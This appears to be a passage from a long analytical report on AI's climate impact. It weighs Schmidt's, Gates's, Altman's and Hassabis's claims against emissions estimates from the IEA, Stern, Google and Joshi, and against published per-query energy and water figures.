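But his claim is about energy, while the climate goals are about emissions. Turk told the same House committee that renewables and storage were the quickest and cheapest power to add, and would make up 93% of the capacity added to US grids in 2025. Schmidt agreed that the country needed more renewables, but also wanted more gas. So AI's demand for power can outweigh the savings from conservation without putting the climate goals out of reach. The outcome depends a good deal on which power sources data centre builders are willing to buy and how long they are willing to wait for them.

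He also puts too much faith in power bills. They give a company a reason to use less electricity per calculation, but they usually include little or no charge for climate damage. A company that wants a small bill will choose gas if it is the fastest or cheapest option.

### What a missed target changes

Further CO2 emissions add to warming whether or not governments meet their climate targets. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at today's level add around 200 billion tonnes of CO2 and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. At that rate, a billion tonnes adds roughly 0.0005°C, whether the world is heading for 1.4°C or 2.8°C. The gap report says that exceeding 1.5°C is not "a single uniform state of risk", and that each further fraction of a degree and each further year above 1.5°C makes irreversible damage more likely, including to ice sheets, permafrost, ocean currents and coral.

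Missing the target probably makes each extra tonne of CO2 more harmful. Economists who model climate damage usually assume that losses grow faster than temperature, so that warming from 2.7°C to 2.8°C does more damage than warming from 1.4°C to 1.5°C. On that assumption, someone who is sure the world will miss the target should put a higher price on a tonne of CO2 than someone who expects the world to meet it.

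Parts of the climate system probably have thresholds, and the best reply on Schmidt's side would be that once the world has passed one, the next tonne of emissions matters less. But there are several thresholds, nobody knows exactly where they lie, and further emissions could still push the world past the others.

In UNEP's smallest-overshoot scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That return would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2, which UNEP is unsure the world can do, and every tonne emitted now adds to the total. Returning to 1.5°C also would not undo the damage from overshoot. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target* reports, from UNEP's September study, that five to ten centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 could double flooding across the Indian Ocean and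 tropical Pacific.

ITPro cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that data centres will emit 2.5 billion tonnes through 2030, three times what they would have emitted without generative AI. The extra 1.7 billion tonnes or so would warm the world by a little under a thousandth of a degree. That is a small amount, and whether its size excuses it is a separate argument. But the warming would be just as small if the world were on course to meet its climate targets, so the claim that they will be missed anyway does not help justify it.

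### Whether limits would forfeit AI's help

Schmidt offered two options: bet on AI, or constrain it and keep the problem. Disconnect objects that he left out a third, in which the world takes climate change seriously and does without generative AI. There are also less drastic options. Constraining AI could mean banning new data centres, but it could also mean requiring them to bring their own new clean power, or building them more slowly. Narrow models that forecast wind or search for battery materials could keep running under any of these constraints, and they are much of what people mean when they talk about AI helping the climate, though how much AI cuts emissions is a separate question.

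Schmidt's own think tank, SCSP, comes close to this position. Its *Memo to the President on AI and Energy* (2024), published the same month as his remarks, argues that AI's demand could speed up the move to clean energy if the United States is "proactive" about reshaping its energy infrastructure. That would take deliberate policy, such as a requirement to buy clean power.

He does have a case against slower growth. If the useful discoveries come only from the largest models, or from companies that need fast growth to pay for them, then limits on growth would delay the discoveries. Because emissions accumulate, a delay of a few years would do real harm, though much less than losing AI's help for good.

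A harder problem for Schmidt's argument is his own reason for pessimism. He thinks the world will miss its targets because it isn't organised to meet them, and better technology would not by itself change that. Solar and wind have outpaced the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement, according to UNEP, yet emissions are still at about their record level. His best answer would be that people will buy clean energy without being told to if it is cheap enough. That may be right, but his bet would then depend on AI making clean energy cheap enough to displace fossil fuels, including in existing power plants, without much help from politics.

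### The bet in numbers

An invented example shows what the bet depends on. Suppose that solving the climate problem is worth 100 units, and that the solution, if it comes, also cleans up any extra emissions from AI. Building AI without limits then causes some extra climate damage only if the solution never comes. Building it with limits causes no extra damage, and AI still has some chance of success.

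Building with limits is worth 100 times the chance of success. Building without them is worth 100 times the higher chance of success, minus the chance of failure times the loss from failure.

| Chance of success with limits | Chance without limits | Cost if AI fails | Value with limits | Value without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 10 | 0 | 23 |
| 28% | 30% | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| 0% | 5% | 10 | 0 | −4.5 |
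| 28% | 30% | 2 | 28 | 28.6 |

If limits would leave AI no chance of success, as Schmidt's wording implies, building without them is an excellent bet at a 30% chance. If AI has a 30% chance without limits and 28% with them, limits are the better choice. They are also the better choice if the chance is 5% without limits and zero with them. But if the loss from failure is 2 instead of 10, building without limits is slightly better even when it raises the chance of success by only two percentage points.

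So even if AI is likely to solve climate change, the case for extra growth depends mostly on how much that growth adds to the chance of success. With a 30% chance and a cost of 10, the bet is worth taking only if limits on growth would lower that chance by more than seven points.

Other assumptions can favour Schmidt's argument. Data centres cause something like 1% of emissions from fuel burning, so a cost of 1 may be more accurate than 10. The bet is then worthwhile if limits would lower the chance of success by more than 0.7 points, which is plausible. But a value of 100 for "solving the problem" is very generous. A discovery in 2040 could not undo the damage of the 2030s, and one that cut emissions by a tenth would not be worth 100. Some gigawatts also raise the chance of success less than others, since one that runs office software does little for fusion research. Schmidt, who invests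 in AI, has not published an estimate of any of these quantities, so his bet is a hunch.

### Gates and the wrong measure

In late October 2025, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published *Three tough truths about climate*, a 17-page memo written for COP30, the UN climate conference in Brazil the following month. He attacked what he called a "doomsday view" of climate change. He wrote that the problem was serious and that the world should keep backing breakthroughs to reach zero emissions, but not by cutting money for health and development in poor countries. In the version on his website, Gates Notes, he wrote that the climate community focuses too much on near-term emissions goals and that improving lives should count "even more than emissions and temperature change".

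The memo presents AI as a tool, for example to help farmers decide what to plant as temperatures rise, and does not defend data centres. Critics made that connection themselves, partly because Gates had told a journalist the year before that he thought AI's benefits were worth the environmental impact. He started Breakthrough Energy in 2015 to speed up clean-energy innovation, and he also founded the reactor developer TerraPower, which stands to gain from demand for carbon-free power.

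Some researchers agreed with him. Hulme (2025), a geographer at Cambridge, restated the memo in *'Three Tough Truths About Climate'*, in terms he has used for years. He argued that climate change is a real risk but not an existential one, and that controlling global temperature is a poor policy target. He would rather treat climate as one of a wider group of aims, such as the UN's development goals. His argument has some merit, because the same tenth of a degree of warming does far more harm to a farmer without irrigation than to an office worker with air conditioning, and a temperature target doesn't measure that difference.

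Others thought Gates had set up a false choice between climate spending and aid for the poor. Noor (2025), in *Scientists criticize ‘straw man’ arguments in Bill Gates climate memo*, reported for the Guardian that some climate scientists objected to this and to how he portrayed the people he was criticising. Skeptical Science's *On the Gates climate memo* accepts that cheap clean energy has helped lower projected warming from around 3.5°C a decade ago to around 2.7°C, but calls a focus on one precise figure for 2100 "problematically reductionist". Emissions are only one of three things that will determine future warming, and current policies set neither a ceiling nor a floor on emissions, so warming could be well above 2.7°C.

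In *Climate Gates*, the environmental writer Bill McKibben responded to Gates by describing that week's extreme weather. Climate change had strengthened Hurricane Melissa's winds by 10%, according to scientists at Climate Central, and Hue, Vietnam, had received five feet of rain in a day. If progress is measured by whether lives improve in poor countries, as Gates prefers, emissions still matter because they are one of the things making those lives worse.

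Gates told the Associated Press, in PBS's *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions*, that people who think climate is unimportant would not agree with his memo. The agency disclosed that his foundation pays for some of its coverage of Africa. Donald Trump then said Gates had admitted to being "completely WRONG" about climate change. Gates told Axios that the president had misread him, which is fair, since the memo supports cutting emissions to zero and increasing innovation to get there.

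The memo's argument does little to justify AI companies' emissions. It depends on aid budgets being small, so that a dollar a donor spends on cutting emissions cannot be spent on malaria. Hyperscalers do not face that trade-off, because the money they save by powering a data centre with gas turbines instead of new wind farms does not go to vaccines.

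## The argument that AI will repay its emissions

Schmidt bet that AI would solve the climate problem but did not say how, by when or by how much. Other executives have supplied some of these details, and a few have given figures. They compare the emissions that AI causes with the emissions it helps other people avoid. If the savings are larger, a company can admit that its own footprint is growing and still claim a net benefit for the climate.

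### Who has made the promise

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age". He predicted "astounding triumphs", among them "fixing the climate", a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. He cited "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy" but named no technology that would fix the climate. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, reads the essay as an appeal to governments for chips and power, probably timed for the UN General Assembly. At the time, OpenAI was raising more than $6 billion, and Altman chaired the fusion company Helion.

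Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more careful in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He expects AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, and to make cutting emissions "far less costly and disruptive". But he adds that technology "isn't the only thing restricting progress on climate change", because human society also limits it.

Neither man wrote that these benefits excuse data centres' emissions. Temple (2024), a climate journalist at MIT Technology Review, thought Altman had implied it by suggesting that AI's current electricity use hardly matters if AI will bring abundant clean power in the future. Temple wrote that nobody is in a position to make that promise.

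Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google's AI lab DeepMind, said in March 2025 that AI's energy consumption was "going to be very small compared to the amount of savings", and called its reputation as a heavy energy user a "misnomer" (UKTN, 2025). In Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he said he saw no way to solve climate change except through more technology, because he doubted that countries would act together fast enough. In February 2026 he told a Fortune podcast that AI would find new materials and bring breakthroughs in fusion or solar power, in a golden era of discovery 10 to 15 years away (Fortune, 2026).

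The journalists Ambrose and Hern reported in June 2024 that Gates also expected AI to help rather than hinder efforts to meet climate targets. He thought data centres would add at most 6% to the load, and was certain that AI would save more than that.

Google has made the argument most often. In April 2026 five of its leaders, including Brandt, published *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026). They write that if people develop and use AI responsibly, its environmental benefits "will vastly outweigh its costs", but that success is "not guaranteed" and a good outcome "isn't an inherent trait of the technology". Their position is much more guarded than that of Hassabis, who also works for Google.

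### Optimising and discovering

AI can cut emissions by running existing systems better. A model can choose a route that burns less petrol, time traffic lights so that fewer cars stop, or forecast wind so that a grid operator keeps fewer gas plants on standby. It can also help scientists develop new technology, such as a better battery material or a way to control the plasma in a fusion reactor.

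A company can test the first kind of saving. Vahdat and colleagues describe a trial on 2,400 transatlantic American Airlines flights, in which a Google model predicted where planes would form contrails, the line-shaped clouds that cause about 35% of aviation's warming. Flights that followed the avoidance plans formed contrails at a 62% lower rate than a comparison group. The figure covers only flights that followed the plans, so it overstates the reduction an airline would get by giving every pilot a plan, but the observed difference is large.

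Nobody can measure the second kind of saving in a trial. If AI helps physicists build a working fusion plant in 2040, the saving depends on when they would have built one without AI and on how many coal and gas plants fusion then replaces. The possible savings are far larger than those from a route planner, but also more uncertain.

Executives often switch between two arguments without saying so. Altman and Hassabis promise discoveries, while the numbers that Google cites come almost entirely from optimisation and the faster spread of existing technology. Evidence for one argument doesn't support the other. For example, a good estimate of what route planning saves is no evidence about fusion.

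### Where "5 to 10%" comes from

The most repeated estimate came into wide use in November 2023, just before the COP28 climate conference. In *Accelerating climate action with AI*, Matias and Brandt (2023) wrote for Google that AI could help cut world greenhouse-gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, which they compared to the total emissions of the European Union. The estimate came from a new report that Google had commissioned from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG).

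*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traced the 5 to 10% figure to a 2021 BCG report, which introduced it with the words "Research shows". The only basis BCG gave was its own experience of helping clients use AI. The 2023 report describes more kinds of project but has no calculation that scales them up to the whole world. Two of the paper's four researchers worked for Hugging Face and Salesforce, companies that have no reason to talk AI down, and most of the paper corrects exaggerated or misused claims about how much energy AI uses.

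The trouble with that step is easy to see in an invented case. Suppose consultants help ten factories cut their energy use by 10%. Those factories hired consultants because they expected to find waste, so they are probably not typical. Most of the world's emissions also come from places where the same software would do little, such as cattle, cleared forests and the chemistry of cement. Luccioni and colleagues add that many cuts depend on social and political change. They also point to existing standards for estimating avoided emissions, which ask for three things that BCG did not supply:

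- a baseline, meaning an account of what would have happened without the product
- a systematic search for the product's other consequences
- an allowance for rebound, the extra use that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper (a driver who spends less on fuel may drive further)

Ketan Joshi, an Australian energy analyst, had traced the number to the same place. He found that Google was still using it in April 2025, in a policy document aimed at the European Union. At 2025 levels, 5 to 10% of world emissions is 2.9 to 5.8 billion tonnes a year. World emissions were roughly flat that year, and 2030 is now close. Google wrote only that AI "could" cut emissions by this much, so the lack of a visible fall does not refute the claim, but it does make the 2030 date look arbitrary.

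### What Joshi counted

*The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, February 2026) examined what companies and institutions mean by "AI" when they list the ways it helps the climate, and what evidence they give. Joshi split eight prominent documents that argue for a net benefit into 154 separate claims that some use of AI would cut emissions. He labelled each claim by the type of AI and by the strongest source offered for it.

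| | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| **Type of AI** | |
| Traditional | 97% |
| Consumer generative (such as ChatGPT or Gemini) | 3% |
| **Strongest evidence offered** | |
| Published academic research | 26% |
| Corporate reports and websites | 29% |
| Media, campaign groups, institutions, unpublished papers | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Traditional AI here mostly means narrow models that predict, classify images or control machines. Only four claims involved general chatbots and assistants, all from a playbook that Microsoft published in 2023. One was that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, helps developers write code up to 55% faster, which has no obvious connection to emissions. Joshi found no case in which a consumer chatbot had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions.

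Joshi also checked some of the references. The IEA's 2025 report includes an estimate that AI tools can avoid up to half of the material wasted in construction. He traced the estimate to the website of a company that sells construction cost estimates, where he found no primary evidence. He traced a claim about a cruise line's fuel savings to a website with no named human authors.

His sample is small and lopsided. Four of the eight documents come from Microsoft or its staff, two are chapters of the same IEA report, and the others are Google's 2025 environmental report and an academic paper. None comes from Amazon, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic. He doesn't mention anyone else checking his labels, but he has published the spreadsheet, so others can check them.

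Joshi classed "narrow" generative models as traditional AI, such as a model that proposes chemical structures or a chatbot trained only on climate reports. He did the same with 17 unclear cases. This makes sense if the aim is to separate small systems from the huge ones that fill new data centres. But it means that the 97% figure can't show that generative methods are useless for the climate, and the generative models that search for new materials are close to what Hassabis has in mind.

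Joshi's count of claims also doesn't measure how many tonnes of emissions each application saves, and one might save more than the other 153 combined. He left out the modelling behind the large global estimates, and concedes that some of his examples rest on published research with measured savings. His finding that companies document their claims badly is well supported, but counting footnotes isn't enough to establish his conclusion that the case for a net benefit "lacks any credible basis".

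Joshi wrote the report for campaign groups. In *NEW REPORT*, he lists six that supported it, including Beyond Fossil Fuels, Stand.earth and Friends of the Earth US. All six want to restrict fossil fuels or the companies that use them. Their aims don't change his counts, but they probably explain the report's title. In the Guardian's story, which e-mc2.gr reposted as *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*, Google defended its estimates, Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond.

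### The best estimates on the other side

The strongest support for the repayment argument comes from outside the companies, in the IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI. The report estimated that if the energy sector, industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing AI applications, they would save about 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035, around 5% of energy emissions. That is roughly three to five times the emissions it projected from data centres' electricity that year, which were about 300 million tonnes in its central case and 500 million if AI grew faster. (The IEA has since raised its central figure to 350 million.) IEA staff have said the savings would far outweigh the extra emissions even after some rebound.

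The number is for a scenario in which people adopt these tools widely, which the IEA did not predict. It warned that nothing then under way would ensure such adoption, and that the total effect could be marginal without it. Some of the savings used in the model come from published measurements, and others from sources like the two that Joshi traced. Joshi also notes that staff of Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among the report's reviewers. That is normal for an IEA report, and the agency still included the warning.

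In 2025 the economist Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's 2006 review of climate economics, published a higher estimate with co-authors from the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq. They put the emissions saving from AI in power, food and mobility at 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. Vahdat and colleagues now cite this range as their main global figure, and Amy Luers, who leads sustainability science at Microsoft, has cited both it and the IEA's estimate in *Nature*.

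If Stern and his co-authors are right, the saving would close between a fifth and a third of the gap in 2035 between national pledges and the path with the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C. It would also be much larger than data centres' emissions.

But this estimate is a scenario too. It depends on how quickly companies and households take up the technologies that AI improves, and no measurement of AI's effect so far comes close to billions of tonnes. It is also two to four times the IEA's estimate, although the IEA looked at the whole energy system. Both groups were careful, so the gap is a fair indication of how much the estimates depend on assumptions about adoption. Joshi reports the study's net benefit as a 36% cut in global emissions, but 5.4 billion tonnes is only about 9% of the world total. The 36% is probably a share of the difference between business-as-usual emissions and a climate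 target.

Both estimates are of potential savings, and neither counts all of AI's effects on emissions. For instance, oil and gas companies use AI to find and extract more fuel, so a total that includes better wind forecasts but not better drilling will be too favourable. Models of the whole economy, which also count the emissions from any growth that AI causes, are part of a separate debate.

### Google's 41 million tonnes

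Google is unusual in publishing an estimate for its own products. Brandt writes that nine of them helped people, cities and companies cut emissions by 41 million tonnes in 2025, about three times Google's own emissions. The nine are Google Earth, Nest thermostats, fuel-efficient routing in Maps, suggestions of other ways to travel, the Green Light system for traffic signals, the contrail forecasts, the driverless taxis from Google's sister company Waymo, a solar mapping service and an energy-access project.

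Google's "three times" compares the 41 million tonnes with its ambition-based footprint, the smallest of its published totals. The ratio is about two against the Protocol total of 18.8 million tonnes, and 1.3 against the location-based total of 31.2 million.

The 41 million tonnes is also the less certain of the two quantities. Google can measure how many drivers chose the suggested route, but it has to estimate what they would have done otherwise. For Waymo, the estimate depends on whether the passenger would have taken a petrol car, an electric car, a bus or no trip at all. The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* notes that Google describes the data as not independently verified and is still refining its methods.

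The solar service shows how much the baseline can matter. It uses aerial images and machine learning to map roofs worth fitting with solar panels. In its 2025 environmental report, Google credited the service with helping partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, about 6,000 times the 1,000 tonnes emitted to run it. Joshi found in the footnotes that the 6 million tonnes represents all the emissions the panels avoided. Google did not estimate how many households would have bought panels without the tool, and many surely would have.

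If the tool was responsible for only one installation in twenty, its credited savings would fall from 6 million tonnes to 300,000. That is still 300 times its own emissions, so the tool looks well worth running on almost any assumption. The same discount would cut the company-wide savings from 41 million tonnes to about 2 million, far below Google's footprint on any method. About a third of the 41 million tonnes would have to be due to Google to offset its ambition-based footprint, and about three-quarters to offset its location-based total.

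Google's most convincing figure is much smaller. Running the contrail model emitted 380 tonnes in 2025, and Google estimates that the forecasts avoided 3,000. The comparison includes the model's own emissions, and a trial supports the effect, but a saving of this size would do little to slow climate change.

| Estimate | Saving | What somebody measured | What is modelled or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
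| BCG for Google | 5–10% of world emissions by 2030 | Results for some clients | That the whole world could do the same |
| IEA | About 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 | Savings in some existing projects | Wide adoption across the energy system |
| Stern and co-authors | 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 | Nothing on that scale | Uptake and effect in power, food and mobility |
| Google's nine products | 41 million tonnes in 2025 | How people used the products | What they would have done otherwise |

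Google also hopes to help others cut a billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2030. To get there from 41 million tonnes in 2025, it would need to nearly double the figure every year. The total rose from 26 million tonnes in 2024, but some of that growth came from counting nine products instead of five.

### Whether climate action is short of inventions

AI is a growing part of science in 2026. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, which won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. Google's weather models make useful forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead, and in 2025 one of them helped forecast the start of the monsoon for 38 million Indian farmers. DeepMind also works with the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems on simulating and controlling plasma. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, now produce original results as well. The claim that machines can't discover anything is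 therefore no longer a good reason to reject the repayment argument.

AI could also offset its emissions more easily than it seems, if it led to a big enough discovery. On the IEA's projections, generating electricity for data centres will emit roughly 3 billion tonnes over the ten years to 2035. A technology that cut world emissions by 5% would save about that much every year. If AI brought such a technology into wide use one year sooner, it would offset a decade of data-centre emissions. This is the best argument for Hassabis's view, and it doesn't depend on an implausible breakthrough.

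The argument depends on the technology being in use a year sooner, not just invented a year sooner. In a February 2025 commentary for Project Syndicate, Elsayed-Ali argued that even a superintelligent AI that delivered fusion would face the political and economic obstacles of the energy transition. He wrote that many of the technologies for reaching net zero already exist, and that conflicting interests are delaying their spread. The IEA's 2023 roadmap to net zero gives a rough measure of how much new technology is needed. In it, technologies that were not yet on the market supply about 35% of the cuts needed by 2050, and existing ones supply the rest. AI could therefore help fill a real gap, mostly in the later decades and in hard cases such as steel, cement and aviation. But most of the work, and nearly all of it this decade, is building things that engineers already know how to build.

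Google's experience supports this. None of the obstacles Brandt blames for the company's slow progress on carbon-free power is a missing invention. In Asia, she also cites scarce land and high construction costs. A better solar cell would ease the land problem a little but wouldn't shorten the queue.

Microsoft's chief sustainability officer has taken a much stronger position than Google. She wrote on LinkedIn that "we will not see a large-scale shift to carbon-free energy" without the advances AI promises (quoted in Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026, *The environmental impact of ICT*). But the growth of solar and wind since the Paris Agreement shows that a large-scale shift has already begun, and generative AI contributed very little to it.

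Hassabis could answer the argument about politics as Schmidt might, by saying that clean power will spread without a treaty if it is cheap enough. Amodei makes a similar point when he writes that AI could render many objections to climate policy "moot". Solar panels are good evidence for this. They spread largely because they became cheap, and even governments that cared little about the climate bought them. But political decisions first helped to make them cheap, because Germany, China and others subsidised them for years.

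Amodei also gives a counterexample in a passage on people who refuse new technology, where he writes that the technologies society truly hampers, "like nuclear power", tend to be matters of collective decision. Fission has been available for seventy years and emits almost no carbon, yet many countries have chosen not to build it. A fusion plant would need a site, a licence, a grid connection and a public willing to live near it. In a transcript published by Versolexis, Hassabis calls fusion a "root node" because cheap clean energy would make other things possible, such as desalination almost anywhere, but those benefits would come only once the plants were running.

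AI can also help with bottlenecks in deployment. Tapestry, a project at Google's parent company, has built a tool with PJM, the grid operator for 67 million Americans, that checks one part of a power plant's application for a connection in under ten minutes. Long waits for a connection are a major obstacle to clean power, so this use of AI may help the climate more this decade than any new material. But the tool covers only one step of a long process, and people still have to study the effects on the grid and build the lines. The Heart of Tech notes that the argument is circular, because data centres are part of the reason the queues are so long.

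### Whether the savings need the new data centres

Suppose the savings are real and large. They would justify the building boom only if they depended on it.

The savings from optimisation mostly don't depend on generative AI. None of Google's nine products is a chatbot. Running the solar tool and the contrail model emitted about 1,400 tonnes a year in total, less than 0.01% of Google's location-based emissions. The IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes covers only applications that already exist. Adopting them widely would take more servers than today, but the equipment maker Schneider Electric, whose scenarios Joshi cites, expects generative AI to use between six and fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. David Rolnick, who co-founded the research group Climate Change AI and has spent years promoting machine learning as a way to cut emissions, makes the same objection: "We can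 have the former without the latter."

Hassabis blurred this difference in March 2025 when he argued that a developer trains a model once and can then run it for a very large number of people with little energy. That describes a weather model well. It fits a popular chatbot much less well, because each answer uses little energy but the number of answers is enormous. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a 2022 breakdown from Facebook's AI researchers, in which running finished models took about 70% of the power, training 20% and experiments 10%.

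Vahdat and colleagues address the problem by defining "AI" as the "full stack" of frontier models, chips and software developed together as a unit, and they write that realising AI's benefits "requires investing in data centers". Under that definition, emissions savings from traffic lights count in favour of a data centre that mostly answers questions and generates video. The two kinds of work do help each other to some extent, since they share chips and engineers, but the paper gives no figure for how much of the new capacity the climate tools would use.

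The case is better for scientific discovery. General models do useful research now, and they need a great deal of computing power both to train and to run. Joshi collected 154 claims in September and October 2025, mostly from earlier documents, so the count of only four about generative AI understates what such models might contribute today. Another argument is that commercial AI funds science. DeepMind developed AlphaFold with the profits of an advertising company, and a lab that earns nothing from chatbots may not be able to afford fusion research. This argument is plausible, and if it is right, the science would justify some of the boom.

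Outsiders can't work out how much of AI's energy use goes to science. Joshi found that Meta, Microsoft and Google each name AI as a main cause of their rising energy use, but none publishes how much of the growth is due to AI, let alone how much goes to science. Google has published the energy used by a typical Gemini text prompt, so he thinks it could produce a company-wide estimate. A company that wanted to defend its new data centres as an investment in climate research could state what share of their computing time goes to that research, and people could then judge whether ten more gigawatts would add much to it.

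Altman's essay gives a different reason for building. He wrote that without enough infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource that people fight wars over, and "mostly a tool for rich people". This may be a good argument for making computing power plentiful and cheap for everyone, but people will use it for whatever they like, and very little of that will be fixing the climate.

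## The argument that AI's footprint is small

Unlike the argument that AI will offset its emissions, the argument that its footprint is small doesn't depend on future savings, because there would be little to offset. Speakers differ on what they count as the footprint. Sam Altman argues that one ChatGPT answer uses very little energy and water, but concedes that AI's total energy use is a fair concern. Al Gore, the former US vice president and co-founder of an investment firm, says that even the total is modest compared with other sources of greenhouse gas.

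### Altman in New Delhi

Altman gave a public interview hosted by The Indian Express on 20 February 2026, while he was in New Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). Anant Goenka, the newspaper group's executive director (TechRound, 2026), asked him whether a single ChatGPT query really used 17 gallons of water and as much energy as 1.5 iPhone charges (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman defends AI's resource consumption*, 2026).

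Altman called the claim about water use "completely untrue, totally insane". He said data centres used to cool their servers by evaporating water, but "we don't do that" any more (Business Today, 2026). He did think it was fair to worry about energy use, "not per query, but in total", because the world now uses so much AI (Ammon News, *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans use a lot of energy, too*). He called for a quick move to nuclear, wind and solar power, and has himself invested in fusion.

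Bill Gates had suggested that the efficiency of the human brain shows how much more efficient AI could become, according to TechCentral.ie's *Altman pushes back on rumours about ChatGPT’s high water consumption* (2026). Altman made headlines by replying, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." He counted 20 years of life and food, and then the evolution of the 100 billion people who had ever lived.

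Reporters disagree about which comparison Altman thought fair. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* and TechCentral.ie report that he wanted to compare the energy used by an already trained model and by a person to answer the same question, and thought AI had "probably" caught up. SiliconANGLE reports that he counted the training of both the model and the person. The two comparisons give very different results, so both are worth calculating.

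### The energy behind one answer

Altman wrote in a June 2025 blog essay that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), which an oven uses in about a second. Later that year, Google reported in a technical paper on its Gemini assistant that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.34 Wh | 0.24 Wh |
| What it describes | The "average" ChatGPT query | The median text prompt in the Gemini apps |
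| Method | None published | Measured on Google's own servers |
| Counted | Not stated | AI chips, the computers around them, idle spare machines, cooling and power losses |
| Left out | Not stated | Training, making the hardware, networks, users' devices, images and video |

Google's figure drops from 0.24 Wh to 0.10 Wh if Google counts only the chips working on the prompt, so two accurate studies of the same answer could differ by a factor of 2.4 depending on what they include.

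*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) adjusts 134 published estimates from 13 sources to a common boundary. Its reference value for a short chat answer is 0.34 Wh, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh. The reference value exactly matches Altman's figure, but his figure is one of the entries in the database, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. But five independent estimates for the main chat services agree within a factor of 1.8, which is close for a field where published numbers have differed a hundredfold.

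For years, critics of AI spread the much higher figure of 3 Wh per ChatGPT request, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, who told Reuters in 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Someone then took the energy use per search that Google had published in 2009 and multiplied it by ten. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and search has changed greatly since 2009. Luccioni and colleagues found the claim in 53 of the 100 news articles they checked on ChatGPT's energy use.

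Independent researchers agree with Altman on this point. Answering ten short chatbot questions a day uses about 1.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a year, and generating it on an average US grid emits a little under half a kilogram of CO2. World emissions are about 7 tonnes per person a year, so people trying to cut their own footprint can ignore short text questions.

The 1.5 phone charges in Goenka's question come to about 20 Wh, some 60 times Altman's figure. That is far too high for a short answer, reasonable for a hard question put to a model that reasons at length before replying, and too low for many of the tasks people now give AI agents.

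### Water and "we don't do that"

In the same 2025 essay, Altman wrote that an average query uses 0.000085 gallons of water, about a third of a millilitre. Google's figure is 0.26 millilitres, or five drops. The viral claim of 17 gallons is 200,000 times Altman's figure. The most quoted academic estimate, by Li and colleagues for OpenAI's older GPT-3 model, was half a litre for every 10 to 50 answers, including water used at power plants. Altman was right to reject the viral claim, which had no basis.

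His explanation is weaker, because evaporative cooling is still common. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a January 2026 report by the water-technology company Xylem and the research firm Global Water Intelligence, which found that 56% of data centres worldwide use it in some form. Altman was wrong if "we" meant the industry. If he meant OpenAI, the claim is harder to check, because OpenAI runs much of its work in buildings that other companies own. TechSpot noted that he gave no figures for this claim.

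OpenAI's flagship site in Abilene, Texas, does fit his description. It uses a closed loop, which recirculates the same water to cool the chips. Filling the loop takes 8 million gallons from the city's supply, and the system should need little more after that. But closed loops generally get rid of their heat with fans and chillers, which use more electricity than evaporation does.

Generating electricity can use water too, since most gas, coal and nuclear plants boil water to turn their turbines and use more to cool the steam. Google's five-drop figure excludes this water. The Xylem report projects that AI's water use will grow by about 30 trillion litres a year by 2050. Making chips accounts for some 25 trillion litres of that growth and generating power for more than 3 trillion, which leaves under 2 trillion for everything else, including cooling. Cooling, which Altman's reply addressed,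 is the easiest part of the problem to fix, but most of the projected growth would still happen even if every data centre stopped using evaporative cooling.

### Twenty years of food

A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day contains about 2.3 kWh of energy. Over 20 years that adds up to 17 megawatt-hours (MWh).

Companies mostly keep secret how much energy they use to train leading AI models. The largest figure Luccioni and colleagues list is 3,500 MWh, for the main training run of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model that was never among the leaders. Today's best models surely took more, and the table includes a guess of 100 times as much. Its figure for a year of use is based on a billion people each getting ten short answers a day, at 0.34 Wh per answer.

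| | Energy (MWh) | In people fed to the age of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One person's food for 20 years | 17 | 1 |
| Training Llama 4 Scout | 3,500 | about 200 |
| Training a model 100 times as costly (assumed) | 350,000 | about 21,000 |
| A year of ten short answers a day for a billion people (assumed) | 1,240,000 | about 73,000 |

Altman is right that it is unfair to compare the energy of a training run with the 20 watts of a human brain, because the brain also went through a long training that used a lot of energy. By SiliconANGLE's comparison, which counts training on both sides, training one model takes as much energy as raising the people of a small village or a fair-sized town. But the model can then work for hundreds of millions of people at once, which no person can do.

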